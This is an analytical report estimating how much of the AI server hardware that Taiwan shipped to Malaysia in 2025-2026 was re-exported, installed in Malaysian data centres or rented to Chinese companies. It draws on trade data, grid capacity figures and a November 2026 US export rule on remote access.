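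Some of the hardware could have gone elsewhere. DOSM recorded a 60% rise in exports of all goods to Mexico in 2025, from RM18.9 billion to RM30.1 billion. Taiwanese companies build servers in Mexico for American customers, so Malaysian-made boards may account for part of that growth. Exports to the European Union rose by 12%. Neither total separates servers from other goods.

The timing of Malaysia's re-exports in 2025 is about what one would expect if hardware had arrived in the spring and moved on over the following months. In trade statistics, re-exports are usually goods that leave in the same state in which they arrived. A server that only spent a month in a warehouse is a re-export, while a rack built in Johor from imported boards should count as a domestic export. Subtracting domestic exports from total exports in DOSM's tables gives re-exports of all goods. These were RM2.2 billion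 higher in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. The year-on-year increase was RM15.0 billion in the second quarter, RM27.0 billion in the third and RM28.9 billion in the fourth.

But computers, parts and office machines made up only 6% of re-exports from November 2025 to January 2026, while electrical machinery, which includes chips, made up 52%. If they also made up 6% of the extra re-exports in 2025, that share was worth about $1 billion.

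This trade is uneven from month to month. In December 2025, exports of computers, parts and office machines were about RM5.6 billion ($1.4 billion) above the average of the months on either side, and two-thirds of the excess were re-exports. Total exports to the United States rose by RM8.1 billion between November and December, far more than to any other destination, so the United States could have taken the whole excess. Exports to Hong Kong, China and the EU also rose, by smaller amounts. The excess looks like a few large consignments of finished machines, which would not appear in a sample of November alone.

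### The 2026 boom is mostly chips

Malaysia's exports then rose 27.5% in the first half of 2026, with electronics adding nearly RM140 billion in sales, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia's exports jump 27.5 pct on E&E demand in H1* (2026). In October, exports reached a record RM239.2 billion, up 61.1% from a year earlier, and electronics exports rose 87.2% to RM125.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysia Sets Record RM41.8 Billion Trade Surplus Amid U.S. Chip Risks* (2026). If most of these electronics exports were servers, the first deduction would be very large and would largely explain the imports.

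The trade ministry credits semiconductor demand and AI adoption, an explanation that fits both chips and servers. The detailed tables for January 2026, early in the boom, are more useful.

| Electronics exports, RM billion | January 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | 34.1 | 50.6 | +16.5 |
| Parts for computers and office machines | 0.9 | 1.7 | +0.9 |
| Other electronics, including complete computers | 10.0 | 10.2 | +0.2 |
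| Telecommunications and electrical equipment | 5.6 | 8.0 | +2.4 |
| All electronics | 50.6 | 70.5 | +20.0 |

Semiconductors account for 83% of the increase. Putting complete computers under "other electronics" is an inference, but a close match between two increases supports it. Between November and December 2025, that line and the parts line together rose by RM5.84 billion, and the separate category for computers, parts and office machines rose by RM5.85 billion. If the inference is right, computers and their parts supplied about 5% of January's growth, though a fall in some other product could have offset a rise in servers.

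Computers' share of export growth appears higher in December, when electronics exports were RM14.9 billion above December 2024. If December 2024 was an ordinary month for computers, they accounted for RM5.6 billion of that growth, or 38%. A range of 5% to 38% for computers' share therefore seems fair, with chips making up most of the rest.

Export destinations in October 2026 also suggest that chips dominate. Exports to Taiwan nearly quadrupled, from about RM8 billion to RM31.8 billion. Taiwan builds AI servers itself, so it is much more likely to be buying chips packaged and tested in Malaysia than finished racks. Exports to the United States roughly doubled, to RM38.3 billion. If the entire RM19.9 billion increase were servers, it would equal about a third of the growth in electronics, close to the top of the range from the monthly tables.

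If computers made up between 5% and 38% of the extra RM58.5 billion of electronics exported in October, additional computer exports that month were worth $0.7 billion to $5.4 billion. That share may have changed since January as Supermicro's plant grew, so the deduction for 2026 could be several times the deduction for 2025.

### The deduction for 2025

The export values need two corrections, one for the value that Malaysian plants add and one for exports that contain no AI hardware at all. The calculation is:

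**imports explained = computer exports × share that is AI hardware × imported share of the price**

The $5.8 billion of computers and parts that Malaysia exported to the United States is a reasonably firm starting point, but its exports to other countries are much less certain. Malaysia's worldwide exports of computers, parts and office machines ran at RM6 billion to RM7 billion in an ordinary month of 2025, with more in December, which suggests about $20 billion for the year. Subtracting $7 billion for the United States, which includes printers, leaves about $13 billion for other countries.

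The growth in American sales roughly indicates what share of them was AI hardware. An increase of $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion is between a quarter and two-fifths of the 2025 total, so the middle case uses a third. The share was probably lower outside America, because data-centre companies there buy fewer racks and Malaysia has long exported disk drives and printers around the world. GPU boards make up most of the cost of an AI server, so the imported share of its price should be high. The percentages in the table are assumptions, with deliberately wide ranges.

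| Case | AI share, exports to the US | AI share, other exports | Imported share of price | Imports explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0% | 70% | $0.4 billion |
| Middle | One third | 10% | 80% | $2.6 billion |
| High | 75% | 25% | 90% | $6.8 billion |

The high case is generous because it assumes that three-quarters of the American figure is AI hardware, when that figure also includes laptops and disk drives. Some of the $13 billion also went to China and Hong Kong, and any controlled GPUs in those shipments were lawful exports only if the seller had a licence.

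The middle case explains 27% of Malaysia's 2025 imports if they totaled $9.7 billion, and 13% if they totaled $19.3 billion. The share may be closer to 27%, because Malaysia's records point to a smaller import total than Taiwan's growth rate does. Malaysia recorded RM35.9 billion (about $10 billion) more in imports of all goods from Taiwan in 2025 than in 2024. Server hardware imports could have reached $15 billion only if imports of other goods from Taiwan had not grown.

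### If the racks hold ordinary servers

The deduction depends on the plants putting GPUs into what they build. Suppose a Johor factory exports $1 billion of racks. If they are AI racks and 80% of the price is imported hardware, they account for $800 million of imports. If they hold general-purpose servers, which run websites and databases on ordinary processors, they account for almost none of the surge in GPU boards. The factory's level of activity and the export code would be the same in both cases.

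The evidence that Wiwynn assembled AI servers in Malaysia for export is mixed. The company chose Johor in 2021 to supply racks for cloud data centres, and its second plant makes motherboards, which both ordinary and AI servers need. Taipei Times (2022) names Meta as one of Wiwynn's main customers, but Meta buys both types of server. However, Wiwynn said when it opened the plant that the site would let it deliver AI servers, and Taiwan was evidently shipping Malaysia many GPU boards that someone had to build into machines. But data centres in Malaysia could have bought the finished machines, in which case the boards belong under local installation.

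The low case assumes that the plants mainly make general-purpose servers. Lawful exports of AI hardware assembled in Malaysia would then account for $0.4 billion, or 2% to 4% of the year's imports, and nearly all of the imported hardware would have to be in Malaysian data centres, in storage or unlawfully diverted.

Malaysia's trade ministry may be able to narrow the range using the export permits it introduced in July 2025, which also cover American AI chips in transit. Exporters must notify the ministry 30 days ahead for goods that are not on the country's strategic-items list. If the permits give the number of GPUs and the buyer, they would show how many GPUs left in Johor-built racks and their intended destinations. The permits would not cover the months when imports first surged, but Wiwynn and Supermicro should have shipping records for those months.

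## Whether Malaysia's data centres could hold the imported servers

Malaysia's data centres had enough spare power in mid-2025 to run all the hardware that Taiwan shipped there from January to April. It is harder to tell whether they did. Their electricity use rose fast enough over the following year to account for the low estimate of 2025's imports. The high estimate fits only if the servers were expensive recent models or ran well below full power.

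### Why companies built in Johor

Singapore was the region's main data-centre hub, but it is short of land and power. Its government paused approvals for new data centres in 2019 and has since released capacity only in small batches. Johor is close enough to serve the same customers over fibre-optic cable, and it had large plots for sale. Microsoft bought about 270 acres there between November 2023 and February 2025, according to *Powering Malaysia's Next Infrastructure Supercycle* (Teh, 2026), a report for the investment bank Kenanga.

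Power was also easier to get. Tenaga Nasional (TNB), peninsular Malaysia's electric utility, runs a fast-track scheme called the Green Lane Pathway for connecting data centres. Princeton Digital Group used it for a 190-megawatt campus at Sedenak, in Johor, according to Bernama, the national news agency.

Fulcrum reported that Johor's data-centre committee put the state's capacity at 10 megawatts at the start of 2021 and about 1,300 in November 2024, and expected it to reach 2,700 by 2027. Fortune (2025) put it at more than 1,500 megawatts in 2024. In February 2025, Malaysia's trade minister told parliament that 11 projects in Johor had a combined capacity of 2,248 megawatts. Eight in the Klang Valley, around Kuala Lumpur, had only 108. But all the data centres in the country were using just 434.5 megawatts at the time, according to The Star's *Data centres in Malaysia use 434.5 megawatts,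 says Tengku Zafrul* (2025), so most of Johor's reported capacity was not yet in use.

The operators are a mix of local conglomerates, regional specialists and American cloud companies:

| Operator | Site | Size and status |
|---|---|---|
| YTL Power | Johor | 150 MW, full by June 2026; 200 MW more due by June 2027 |
| Princeton Digital Group | Sedenak, Johor | 190 MW, connected to the grid |
| TM Nxera | Iskandar Puteri, Johor | 280 MW contracted; first phase due in 2026 |
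| Yondr | Sedenak, Johor | Main building contract due for completion in February 2026 |
| Google | Elmina, Selangor | First phase about 100 MW, due in early 2026 |

YTL's figures come from Business Today's *Malaysia’s Energy Sector Receive Fresh Boost From DC Growth* (2026), TM Nxera's from TechNode Global, and Google's from Garasi Bernama's *The Rise of Data Centres*. Another large operator, Singapore-based DayOne, announced Malaysian supply contracts in June 2026 covering about 1.5 gigawatts of solar panels (DayOne, 2026).

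Much less is known about the tenants, who own or rent the servers inside. The law firm Pinsent Masons names TikTok, Nvidia and Microsoft among the companies investing in Johor, but non-disclosure agreements cover most projects. Teoh (2026) pointed out in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that Malaysian rules do not require a data centre to reveal its end users.

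### From approval to electricity use

A data centre passes through several stages before it can run a server, and published totals often combine data centres at different stages. The government approves the investment, the operator signs a supply contract with TNB, and builders put up the halls. Once TNB completes the grid connection, the operator can switch on servers, usually one hall at a time.

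Investment approvals are the largest numbers but the least useful. According to Teoh, the government approved RM1.25 billion of data-centre investment in 2021 and RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports figures from the investment authority MIDA that put the 2026 total, including cloud computing, at RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) across 86 projects by the end of September. The property consultancy Knight Frank counted more than $10 billion of data-centre investment in 2023 and three times as much in 2024. These sums include money that companies will spend years later, some of it on land and buildings, and banks were already delaying loans for new projects in November 2026.

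TNB's figures are more useful because it reports each later stage separately.

| Date | Planned, no supply contract | Contract signed, building not begun | Under construction | Grid connection complete | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | – | – | – | 635 MW (9 projects) | 148 MW (early 2024) |
| Autumn 2024 | – | 1,100 MW (6) | 1,900 MW (8) | 1,700 MW (17) | 248 MW |
| End of 2024 | – | – | – | about 1,900 MW (18) | 405 MW |
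| End of 2025 | – | 7 projects | 14 projects | 4,500 MW (35) | 850 MW |
| Spring 2026 | 25,600 MW (79) | – | 3,700 MW (23) | 4,500 MW (36) | 1,054 MW |

Teh took the year-end figures from TNB's disclosures. The autumn 2024 row comes from The Star's *Higher power needs from data centres to lift TNB* (2024). The spring 2026 project counts come from Ahmad Fuad's *TNB*, and the load figure, which is for March, comes from Focus Malaysia's *Western data centre shift fuels Malaysia’s utility demand*. The 21 unfinished projects at the end of 2025 totalled about 3,000 megawatts.

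TNB counts a project as "complete" once the grid can deliver its power, whether or not the halls are finished or full. At the end of 2025 the data centres were drawing 19% of the power that TNB could deliver to them. Teh describes the rest as pent-up demand that would materialise as operators filled their halls through 2026. TNB's managers had made a similar forecast in late 2024, when they expected use to reach 60% to 70% of connected capacity by the end of the year. It reached 21%, and in March 2026 it was 23%.

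Some of this gap is normal, since an operator orders a connection for a whole campus and then fills the campus over several years. But Malaysia's Energy Commission, which regulates electricity supply, compared operators' requests with their customer commitments and actual consumption, and concluded that some applications were probably speculative. The government wants operators to use 85% of the demand they declare, according to *Data centres consume only about half of declared power capacity* (Choy, 2025). A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that operators sign for more electricity than they need to lock in the price, because the profit can outweigh the penalty for leaving it unused. This is risky because TNB's contracts are "take-or-pay" for the first five years, according to RHB, a Malaysian bank, so an operator pays for contracted power even if it doesn't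 use it.

Two other measures better approximate how much space was ready for servers. The Energy Commission put operators' declared maximum demand at 1,276 megawatts in June 2025, when they were using 603 megawatts, according to W.Media's *Data centers in Malaysia consume 50% of declared demand; risks stranded assets* (2025). The property consultancy JLL estimated that Malaysia had about 1,025 megawatts of operational capacity at the end of 2025, according to NewPages' *Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026* (2026). The declared demand and the operational capacity are both well below half of the capacity that TNB had connected.

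### Why both 1.4 gigawatts and 23,500 megawatts are quoted

In November 2026 *The Straits Times* published two figures for Malaysia's data centres that differ by a factor of about 17. Teoh reported industry estimates of 1,400 megawatts of capacity, about half of it serving the Chinese market. Mustaffa quoted the trade minister, Johari Ghani, as saying that the country's 117 data centres had a combined maximum energy demand of about 23,500 megawatts.

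The larger figure is too high to describe operating data centres. Peninsular Malaysia's total electricity demand, including every home and factory, peaked at a record 21,500 megawatts in April 2026, according to Focus Malaysia. The number of sites is also too high. Bernama's *TNB Supplies Power To 36 Data Centres Through 1Q 2026* counts 36 operating data centres that TNB supplies. The South China Morning Post counted 54 in the whole country at the end of 2024, presumably including small ones.

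Johari's total almost certainly includes sites that companies have only planned. RHB puts the 59 projects with secured supply at 8,300 megawatts. If those 59 are among his 117, the other 58 would need about 15,200 megawatts, or 260 each. That is plausible, because the 79 planned projects on TNB's list average more than 300.

The smaller figure, 1,400 megawatts, fits data centres that were operating in 2026. JLL expected operational capacity to rise from 1,025 to about 2,100 megawatts during the year, which would take it past 1,400 in the spring. In *FY25 Result Above Slightly*, Teh (2026) forecast an addition of 700 megawatts, which would take capacity past 1,400 over the summer. The figure could instead refer to electricity use, which rose by 204 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026 and at that pace would have reached about 1,460 by September. Either way, 1,400 megawatts is the right order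 of magnitude for hardware that could be running. The larger figure, 23,500 megawatts, is too high to test whether the imports would fit, because at the prices used below it would be enough for more than $500 billion of AI servers.

### From megawatts to dollars

The amount of hardware that a data centre can hold depends mostly on its IT load, the power available to the computers themselves. An eight-H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load and costs about $300,000. A hall with 100 megawatts of IT load therefore holds roughly 10,000 of these servers, worth $3 billion. The same conversion gives the IT load for a shipment of known value:

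**IT load needed = (value of hardware ÷ price of one machine) × power drawn by one machine**

Taiwan shipped $6.45 billion of hardware to Malaysia from January to April 2025. That sum would have bought 21,500 such servers, which would need 215 megawatts.

Some of the hardware was probably newer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, come in eight-GPU servers and 72-GPU racks. The table uses round figures of 14 kilowatts for a server and 130 kilowatts for a rack. Its rack prices are the low and high ends of the range calculated earlier from reported GPU prices.

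| Hardware | Power | Price | Value held by 100 MW of IT load | IT load needed for $6.45 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-H100 server | 10 kW | $300,000 | $3.0 billion | 215 MW |
| Eight-GPU Blackwell server | 14 kW | $600,000 | $4.3 billion | 150 MW |
| 72-GPU Blackwell rack, low price | 130 kW | $2.4 million | $1.8 billion | 350 MW |
| 72-GPU Blackwell rack, high price | 130 kW | $6 million | $4.6 billion | 140 MW |

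The power estimate depends more on price than on the model. At the high price, a 72-GPU rack needs less power per dollar than an H100 server, but at the low price it needs much more. Nobody outside the trade knows the mix of models or what buyers paid, so the realistic range for these four months is 140 to 350 megawatts.

Two corrections raise the requirement. The shipments were probably mostly GPU boards, which make up perhaps 80% of a finished server's price. If so, $6.45 billion of boards would go into about $8.1 billion of servers, and the H100 figure would rise from 215 to about 270 megawatts. TNB also measures electricity where it enters the site, so its figures include cooling and other overheads. If these add 30%, a reasonable assumption for a hot climate, 215 megawatts of IT load would require 280 megawatts from the grid.

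A third correction instead lowers the estimate of power needed. If ordinary servers and computer parts made up a tenth of the imports' value, the AI servers would need a tenth less power.

### Was there room in the spring of 2025?

Malaysia's data centres had room for the imported servers even on unfavourable assumptions. In June 2025 operators had declared 1,276 megawatts of demand and were using 603, which left 673 megawatts unused. The early-2025 shipments needed about 280 megawatts from the grid if they were complete H100 servers and 350 if they were boards. In the worst case, with all the hardware being boards for racks at the low price, they needed about 570. Some of the shipments were probably already running by June and counted in the 603, so the real margin was probably wider.

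TNB completed connections for three data-centre projects with a combined maximum demand of 740 megawatts between April and June 2025, according to The Star's *Data centres continue to power TNB prospects* (2025). In theory, those three sites could have held all the servers imported from January to April.

That comparison is too generous, though, because a connection can be ready long before the halls are. Teh estimates that data-centre shells typically take 12 to 18 months to go live. He also lists 22 construction contracts that developers awarded from March 2024 onwards, and none with a stated completion date was due to finish before June 2025. Yondr's main contract at Sedenak, for example, ran from June 2024 to February 2026. So work on most of the halls that could take servers in April 2025 had begun in 2023 or earlier, and the well-known American projects were largely still under construction.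 Teh's list only covers contractors that have made public disclosures, so other halls may have opened sooner.

Whether a data centre can hold the servers also depends on how much power and cooling it can deliver to each cabinet. A cabinet in an ordinary hall typically gets 10 or 20 kilowatts, while a 72-GPU rack needs about 130 kilowatts and liquid cooling. A hall built for websites and databases could have plenty of spare electricity and still be unable to take one. Eight-GPU servers are easier to place because an operator can put just one or two in each cabinet.

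The comparison shows that Malaysia could have housed the servers, but not that anyone installed them there. The declared demand, grid connections and construction contracts would have been the same even if smugglers had sent half of the early-2025 shipments to Shenzhen.

### How much of it was switched on

Electricity use is a better test, because a server that has left the country draws no power in Johor. TNB's figures, compiled by Teh and Focus Malaysia, show electricity use rising every quarter.

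| End of | Data-centre load | Increase on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 405 MW | 157 MW |
| March 2025 | 485 MW | 80 MW |
| June 2025 | 603 MW | 118 MW |
| September 2025 | 710 MW | 107 MW |
| December 2025 | 850 MW | 140 MW |
| March 2026 | 1,054 MW | 204 MW |

Focus Malaysia's *Data centres power up Malaysia’s electricity demand outlook into 2026* gives the June 2025 load as 503 megawatts rather than 603. This is probably a misprint, since the Energy Commission's figure is also 603.

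Data centre load rose by 198 megawatts between December 2024 and June 2025, with no jump to match the one in imports. The January-to-April shipments would have needed about 280 megawatts if they were all H100 servers, installed and running at full power. At that power, roughly 30% of them could not have been running by June, even if all the new load came from these machines. Those servers could have been waiting for space in a data hall, leaving the country in Johor-built racks, or in China. Servers also often run below full power, so more of them could have been running than this estimate implies.

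Operators need some months to install what they import, so comparing over a longer period is fairer. The table below compares each year's imports with the growth in load from March of that year to the following March. It assumes that all the imports were H100 servers and that they ran at full power in Malaysia.

| Hardware from Taiwan | Grid power needed | Growth in load, March to March | Power needed as a share of growth |
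|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: $4.9 billion | 211 MW | 337 MW | 63% |
| 2025, low estimate: $9.7 billion | 420 MW | 569 MW | 74% |
| 2025, high estimate: $19.3 billion | 836 MW | 569 MW | 147% |

Malaysia's data centres could comfortably hold the servers imported in 2024, and also the low estimate for 2025. They could not hold the high estimate for 2025, which would need about 1.5 times the power of all the new load in the country. The middle estimate for hardware that left Malaysia in 2025 inside machines built there is $2.6 billion. Subtracting that lowers the low and high estimates for 2025 to 54% and 127% of the new load.

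Either of two changes to the assumptions could bring the high estimate below 100%. If the hardware was eight-GPU Blackwell servers at $600,000 each, it would need 30% less power per dollar, and the share would fall from 127% to 89%. The share would also fall to 89% if the servers ran at 70% of their rated power. With both changes, it would be 62%, about the same as in 2024. If the hardware was instead low-priced 72-GPU racks, the share would rise to over 200%.

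Both changes are plausible, because Blackwell servers were reaching customers during 2025 and few operators keep every machine at full power all the time. But if imports were near the top of the range, they could all have stayed in Malaysia only if at least one of these changes applied and nearly all the new load was AI.

### How much of the load is AI

TNB doesn't publish the share of its data-centre load that comes from AI servers, and operators have commercial reasons not to disclose it. Data centres also run websites, company databases, social media and online shopping. In early 2024 this ordinary computing must have used most of the power, since all the hardware Taiwan shipped in 2023 would have needed only about 55 of the 148 megawatts then in use.

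AI surely accounted for a larger share of the growth since then, but not all of it. Teh notes that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have together committed more than $16.5 billion to data centres and cloud services in Malaysia since March 2023, and their cloud businesses need many ordinary servers as well as GPUs.

Malaysia's data centres added 569 megawatts of load between March 2025 and March 2026, or about 440 megawatts of IT load after subtracting cooling. If AI servers accounted for half of that IT load, the 220 megawatts would power roughly $6.6 billion of H100 servers. If they accounted for four-fifths, the 350 megawatts would power roughly $15 billion of eight-GPU Blackwell servers. Both estimates use prices for finished servers and assume that the servers run at full power. Boards imported for local assembly would be worth about a fifth less, while the total would be higher if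 servers ran below full power.

Subtracting the middle estimate for lawful exports leaves between $7.1 billion and $16.7 billion of 2025's imports to be explained. That range overlaps almost entirely with the $6.6 billion to $15 billion worth of servers that could have been running in Malaysia's data centres. The electricity figures are therefore consistent with no servers being missing, but also with several billion dollars' worth being elsewhere, if imports were near the top of their range and AI's share of the load was near the bottom of its range.

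Hardware that arrived by other routes leaves slightly less room in the data centres. If the $390 million of servers in Singapore's fraud case had stayed in Malaysia, for example, they would have accounted for about 17 megawatts of the same load.

### Servers without halls, and halls without servers

Some of the servers may have been in storage. Buyers may have rushed in $2.5 billion of hardware before the May 2025 deadline. Running it would take about 110 megawatts from the grid, roughly three months' growth in load. Storing that much hardware could explain why electricity use lagged behind imports in the spring of 2025.

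Storage is a weaker explanation for later months. A GPU loses value as newer models come out and earns its owner nothing while it sits in a crate, so few buyers would choose to store one for a year. By March 2026, load had grown by 451 megawatts since June 2025, enough to absorb the whole backlog several times over if halls had opened for the companies that owned the servers. Any servers imported in early 2025 that were still not running in Malaysia by then need another explanation, such as a delayed building or a resale.

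The empty halls are also ambiguous. Operators may have built ahead of demand and been waiting for customers or GPUs. But a half-empty data centre would also help a company that wanted to divert servers, because the company could back up a false claim about the end user by showing its supplier a real site with a power contract.

National totals can't separate these cases, but figures for single sites might. Megaspeed's reported 136,000 GPUs would fill 17,000 eight-GPU servers. If all the GPUs were H100s, the servers would have an IT load of about 170 megawatts, more than YTL Power's entire operating capacity in mid-2026. Megaspeed may have kept some of its hardware outside Malaysia, and its purchase of 52.5 acres in Johor in August 2025, reported in Teh's list, suggests that it wanted more space. But a tenant of that size should show up in the electricity readings of the sites it uses. TNB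 has those readings and the operators know which halls each tenant rents, so together they could check whether a company's power use matches the servers it says it has installed.

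## Servers that stay in Malaysia and serve Chinese companies

A server can stay in Johor, the destination on its import papers, and still work for a company in China. Proof that imported servers run in real Malaysian data centres therefore doesn't count against the claim that Chinese demand drove the imports. Since 2022, US rules have largely kept Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips. Mustaffa reports that they turned to leasing computing power in South-East Asia, where other companies could lawfully own the hardware.

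### From the server's owner to its user

A rented server can involve up to four parties. The owner buys it, and a data-centre operator provides space, power and cooling. A cloud company, which is often also the owner, installs the server, keeps it running and sells time on it. The end user logs in remotely to run its own programs.

*Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian arm of Megaspeed, operated Nvidia chips at a YTL data centre in Johor for Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group. YTL was the landlord, Speedmatrix the cloud company and Alibaba the customer. Alibaba also sells cloud services, so its own customers could have been using the chips.

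The cloud company orders servers, the supplier checks who owns the company, and the shipment clears Malaysian customs. The cloud company then signs a lease with a landlord and a service contract with its Chinese customer. Customs officers do not see these agreements because no goods move under them. The landlord needs to know how much power the company will use and whether it can pay, but not who uses the servers.

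| Party | What it had to find out or disclose before November 2026 | What the US rule of November 2026 added |
|---|---|---|
| Server supplier | Whether the buyer's ultimate parent was Chinese | Whether the data centre will supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies |
| Cloud company | Some customer information, if it was an Nvidia partner | Who directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers |
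| Landlord | Nothing about end users under Malaysian rules | The same ownership checks, if it counts as the data centre |
| Chinese end user | No US licence needed to rent | Large rentals now depend on someone else's licence |

The new rule requires "data centers" to check customers, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). That term could cover both the landlord that owns the building and the cloud company that rents space in it.

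### How much capacity serves Chinese companies

Unnamed people in the industry told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts serves the Chinese market, which is the only published estimate of the Chinese share. Outsiders can't check this figure because Malaysia doesn't make data centres disclose their end users. A share of a third or two-thirds would fit the public evidence about as well.

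"The Chinese market" is also a loose term that could cover both a Beijing laboratory training a language model and a Chinese shopping app serving customers in Jakarta. Mustaffa's industry sources say that Malaysian sites also host social media and e-commerce applications, many of which can run on ordinary servers. Few tenants are publicly known. The Speedmatrix report identifies Alibaba as one. ByteDance is plausibly another, because Pinsent Masons lists its subsidiary TikTok among the companies investing in Johor, but an investment there doesn't establish that ByteDance rents AI servers.

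Half of 1.4 gigawatts is 700 megawatts, or about 540 megawatts of IT load after allowing 30% for cooling and other overheads. If half of that load is AI servers, all with eight H100s, Chinese companies are using about 27,000 servers, worth $8 billion and containing 216,000 GPUs. With Blackwell servers, the same power would run roughly 390,000 H100-equivalents, compared with Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 for all the hardware smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The rental figure is for a year later, and both halves used to calculate it are rough, but it is large enough that an account of Chinese access to computing would be incomplete without renting.

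Teoh reports that Nvidia has its own limit, which requires its cloud partners to keep Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. This can be consistent with an estimate of half for the whole country, because the limit applies only to partners, while the estimate covers all data centres, including any that Chinese companies might fill entirely. It is unclear how the limit applies to a landlord's tenants. If YTL, an Nvidia partner, rents a hall to another cloud company, that company's Chinese customers may not count as YTL's business.

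A percentage cap doesn't limit the amount of hardware, either. A partner with 10,000 GPUs could rent 4,900 to Chinese customers, and one with 100,000 could rent 49,000. The cap makes partners find other customers as they grow, which helps Nvidia commercially and perhaps politically, but a Chinese company could still rent a very large cluster.

### What US law allowed before November 2026

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. In BIS's view, a company exported something when it shipped hardware or let a foreigner download software, and selling time on a machine involved neither. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that US controls therefore did not bar data centres from serving customers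 in countries to which the chips could not be exported without a licence.

Under the 2023 ownership test, a supplier needed a licence to sell a server to an Alibaba subsidiary in Johor, but needed none to sell the same server to a Malaysian company, which could put it in the same hall and rent it to Alibaba. Checks on barred users and uses still applied, but ordinary commercial rentals were allowed.

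Washington was moving to close the remote-access gap well before the rule appeared. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted overwhelmingly for the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. Passage by one chamber changed nothing for renters. In the same month, a BIS rule in the Federal Register set conditions for licensing some chip sales to China. The recipient had to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to American users. Chinese companies renting servers in Malaysia still needed no licence.

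### What the November 2026 rule changed

BIS announced *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* in mid-November, and it took effect on 19 November 2026. Its two main parts cover who uses a data centre and where the chips go. The title is the one listed in PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026).

The restriction on use applies worldwide. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips or servers needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking. The restriction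 depends on where the data centre's customer has its headquarters, although Johnson describes it as applying to data centres inside embargoed countries.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. For a given chip, TPP is:

**TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation**

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. A total TPP of 12 million therefore takes about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-GPU servers, which would cost about $28 million and draw just under one megawatt. With the newer B200 chip, about 42 eight-GPU servers would be enough. YTL's operating site in Johor has 150 megawatts, so renting out even 1% of it as AI servers to Chinese companies would probably exceed that threshold. A small company testing a product could stay below it, but a company training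 a large language model almost certainly could not.

Morrison Foerster notes that the threshold applies across "linked data centers", sites that share resources and balance work over a network, so dividing the work among them doesn't avoid the rule. The rule could also apply if a cloud company bought servers for Malaysian banks and later began renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold, even if the current holder had no part in the original sale. There is no minimum share of American content below which a foreign-built server is exempt.

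The restriction on destinations requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, all described in the rule as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". BIS drafted a similar restriction for Malaysia and Thailand in July 2025 but never adopted it. The rule also restores the licence requirement for the older country groups, including Vietnam's, and formally removes most of the AI diffusion rule.

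| Provision | Who is exempt or has more time |
|---|---|
| Licence for data centres serving Chinese companies above 12 million TPP | Recommendation systems for online shops and social media |
| The same licence, for data centres already serving such customers | 90 days to obtain it, until 17 February 2027 |
| Licence for shipments to the five countries | Buyers and users with a US parent, if the seller files reports |
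| Shipments already on their way | 30 days, on conditions |

Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that the exemption for American companies requires monthly reports, and that BIS may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion. The exemption covers only the shipping restriction, so an American cloud company that rented a large cluster in Johor to a Chinese customer would still face the restriction on use.

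The exemption for recommendation systems could be large. Chinese shopping and video companies use GPUs to decide what to show each customer, and the same GPUs can train a language model at night. A landlord can't tell those two jobs apart by reading a power meter. The cloud company might be able to if it monitors what its customers run, but customers have good reasons to object to that.

### Financing and planned capacity

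Financing for Malaysian data centres was still plentiful in October 2026. Seven banks lent DayOne a further RM15 billion ($3.67 billion) for its Johor sites (Hsiao 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*). A month later, bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for upcoming projects had stalled and that they expected delays of up to six months. YTL Power had lost an eighth of its market value, RM5.5 billion, in a week.

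Those losses came before the rule, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive and investors were guessing at what Washington would do next. The stalled deals are therefore evidence of how exposed lenders felt to Chinese customers, but they don't measure the rule's effect. One investment banker said that a data centre has no computing to sell if it can't get GPUs, and that once the US opens a probe "no lender will touch you".

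After the rule appeared, Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left, and that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could struggle for funding. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) also identified reliance on Chinese customers as a weakness, and added that the industry already faced questions about its returns. An unnamed former project manager in Shanghai gave the most pessimistic forecast, saying that up to half of the capacity signed for in South-East Asia may never be built.

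The forecast loss would do limited damage to Malaysia as a whole. RHB puts projects with secured power supply at 8,300 megawatts. Losing half would leave 4,150 megawatts, about four times what all the country's data centres were drawing in March 2026, and some of the lost projects were probably speculative. The damage would fall on particular operators. TNB's contracts make them pay for power they don't use, so a landlord that reserved capacity for a Chinese client could lose the rent and still owe TNB for the unused power.

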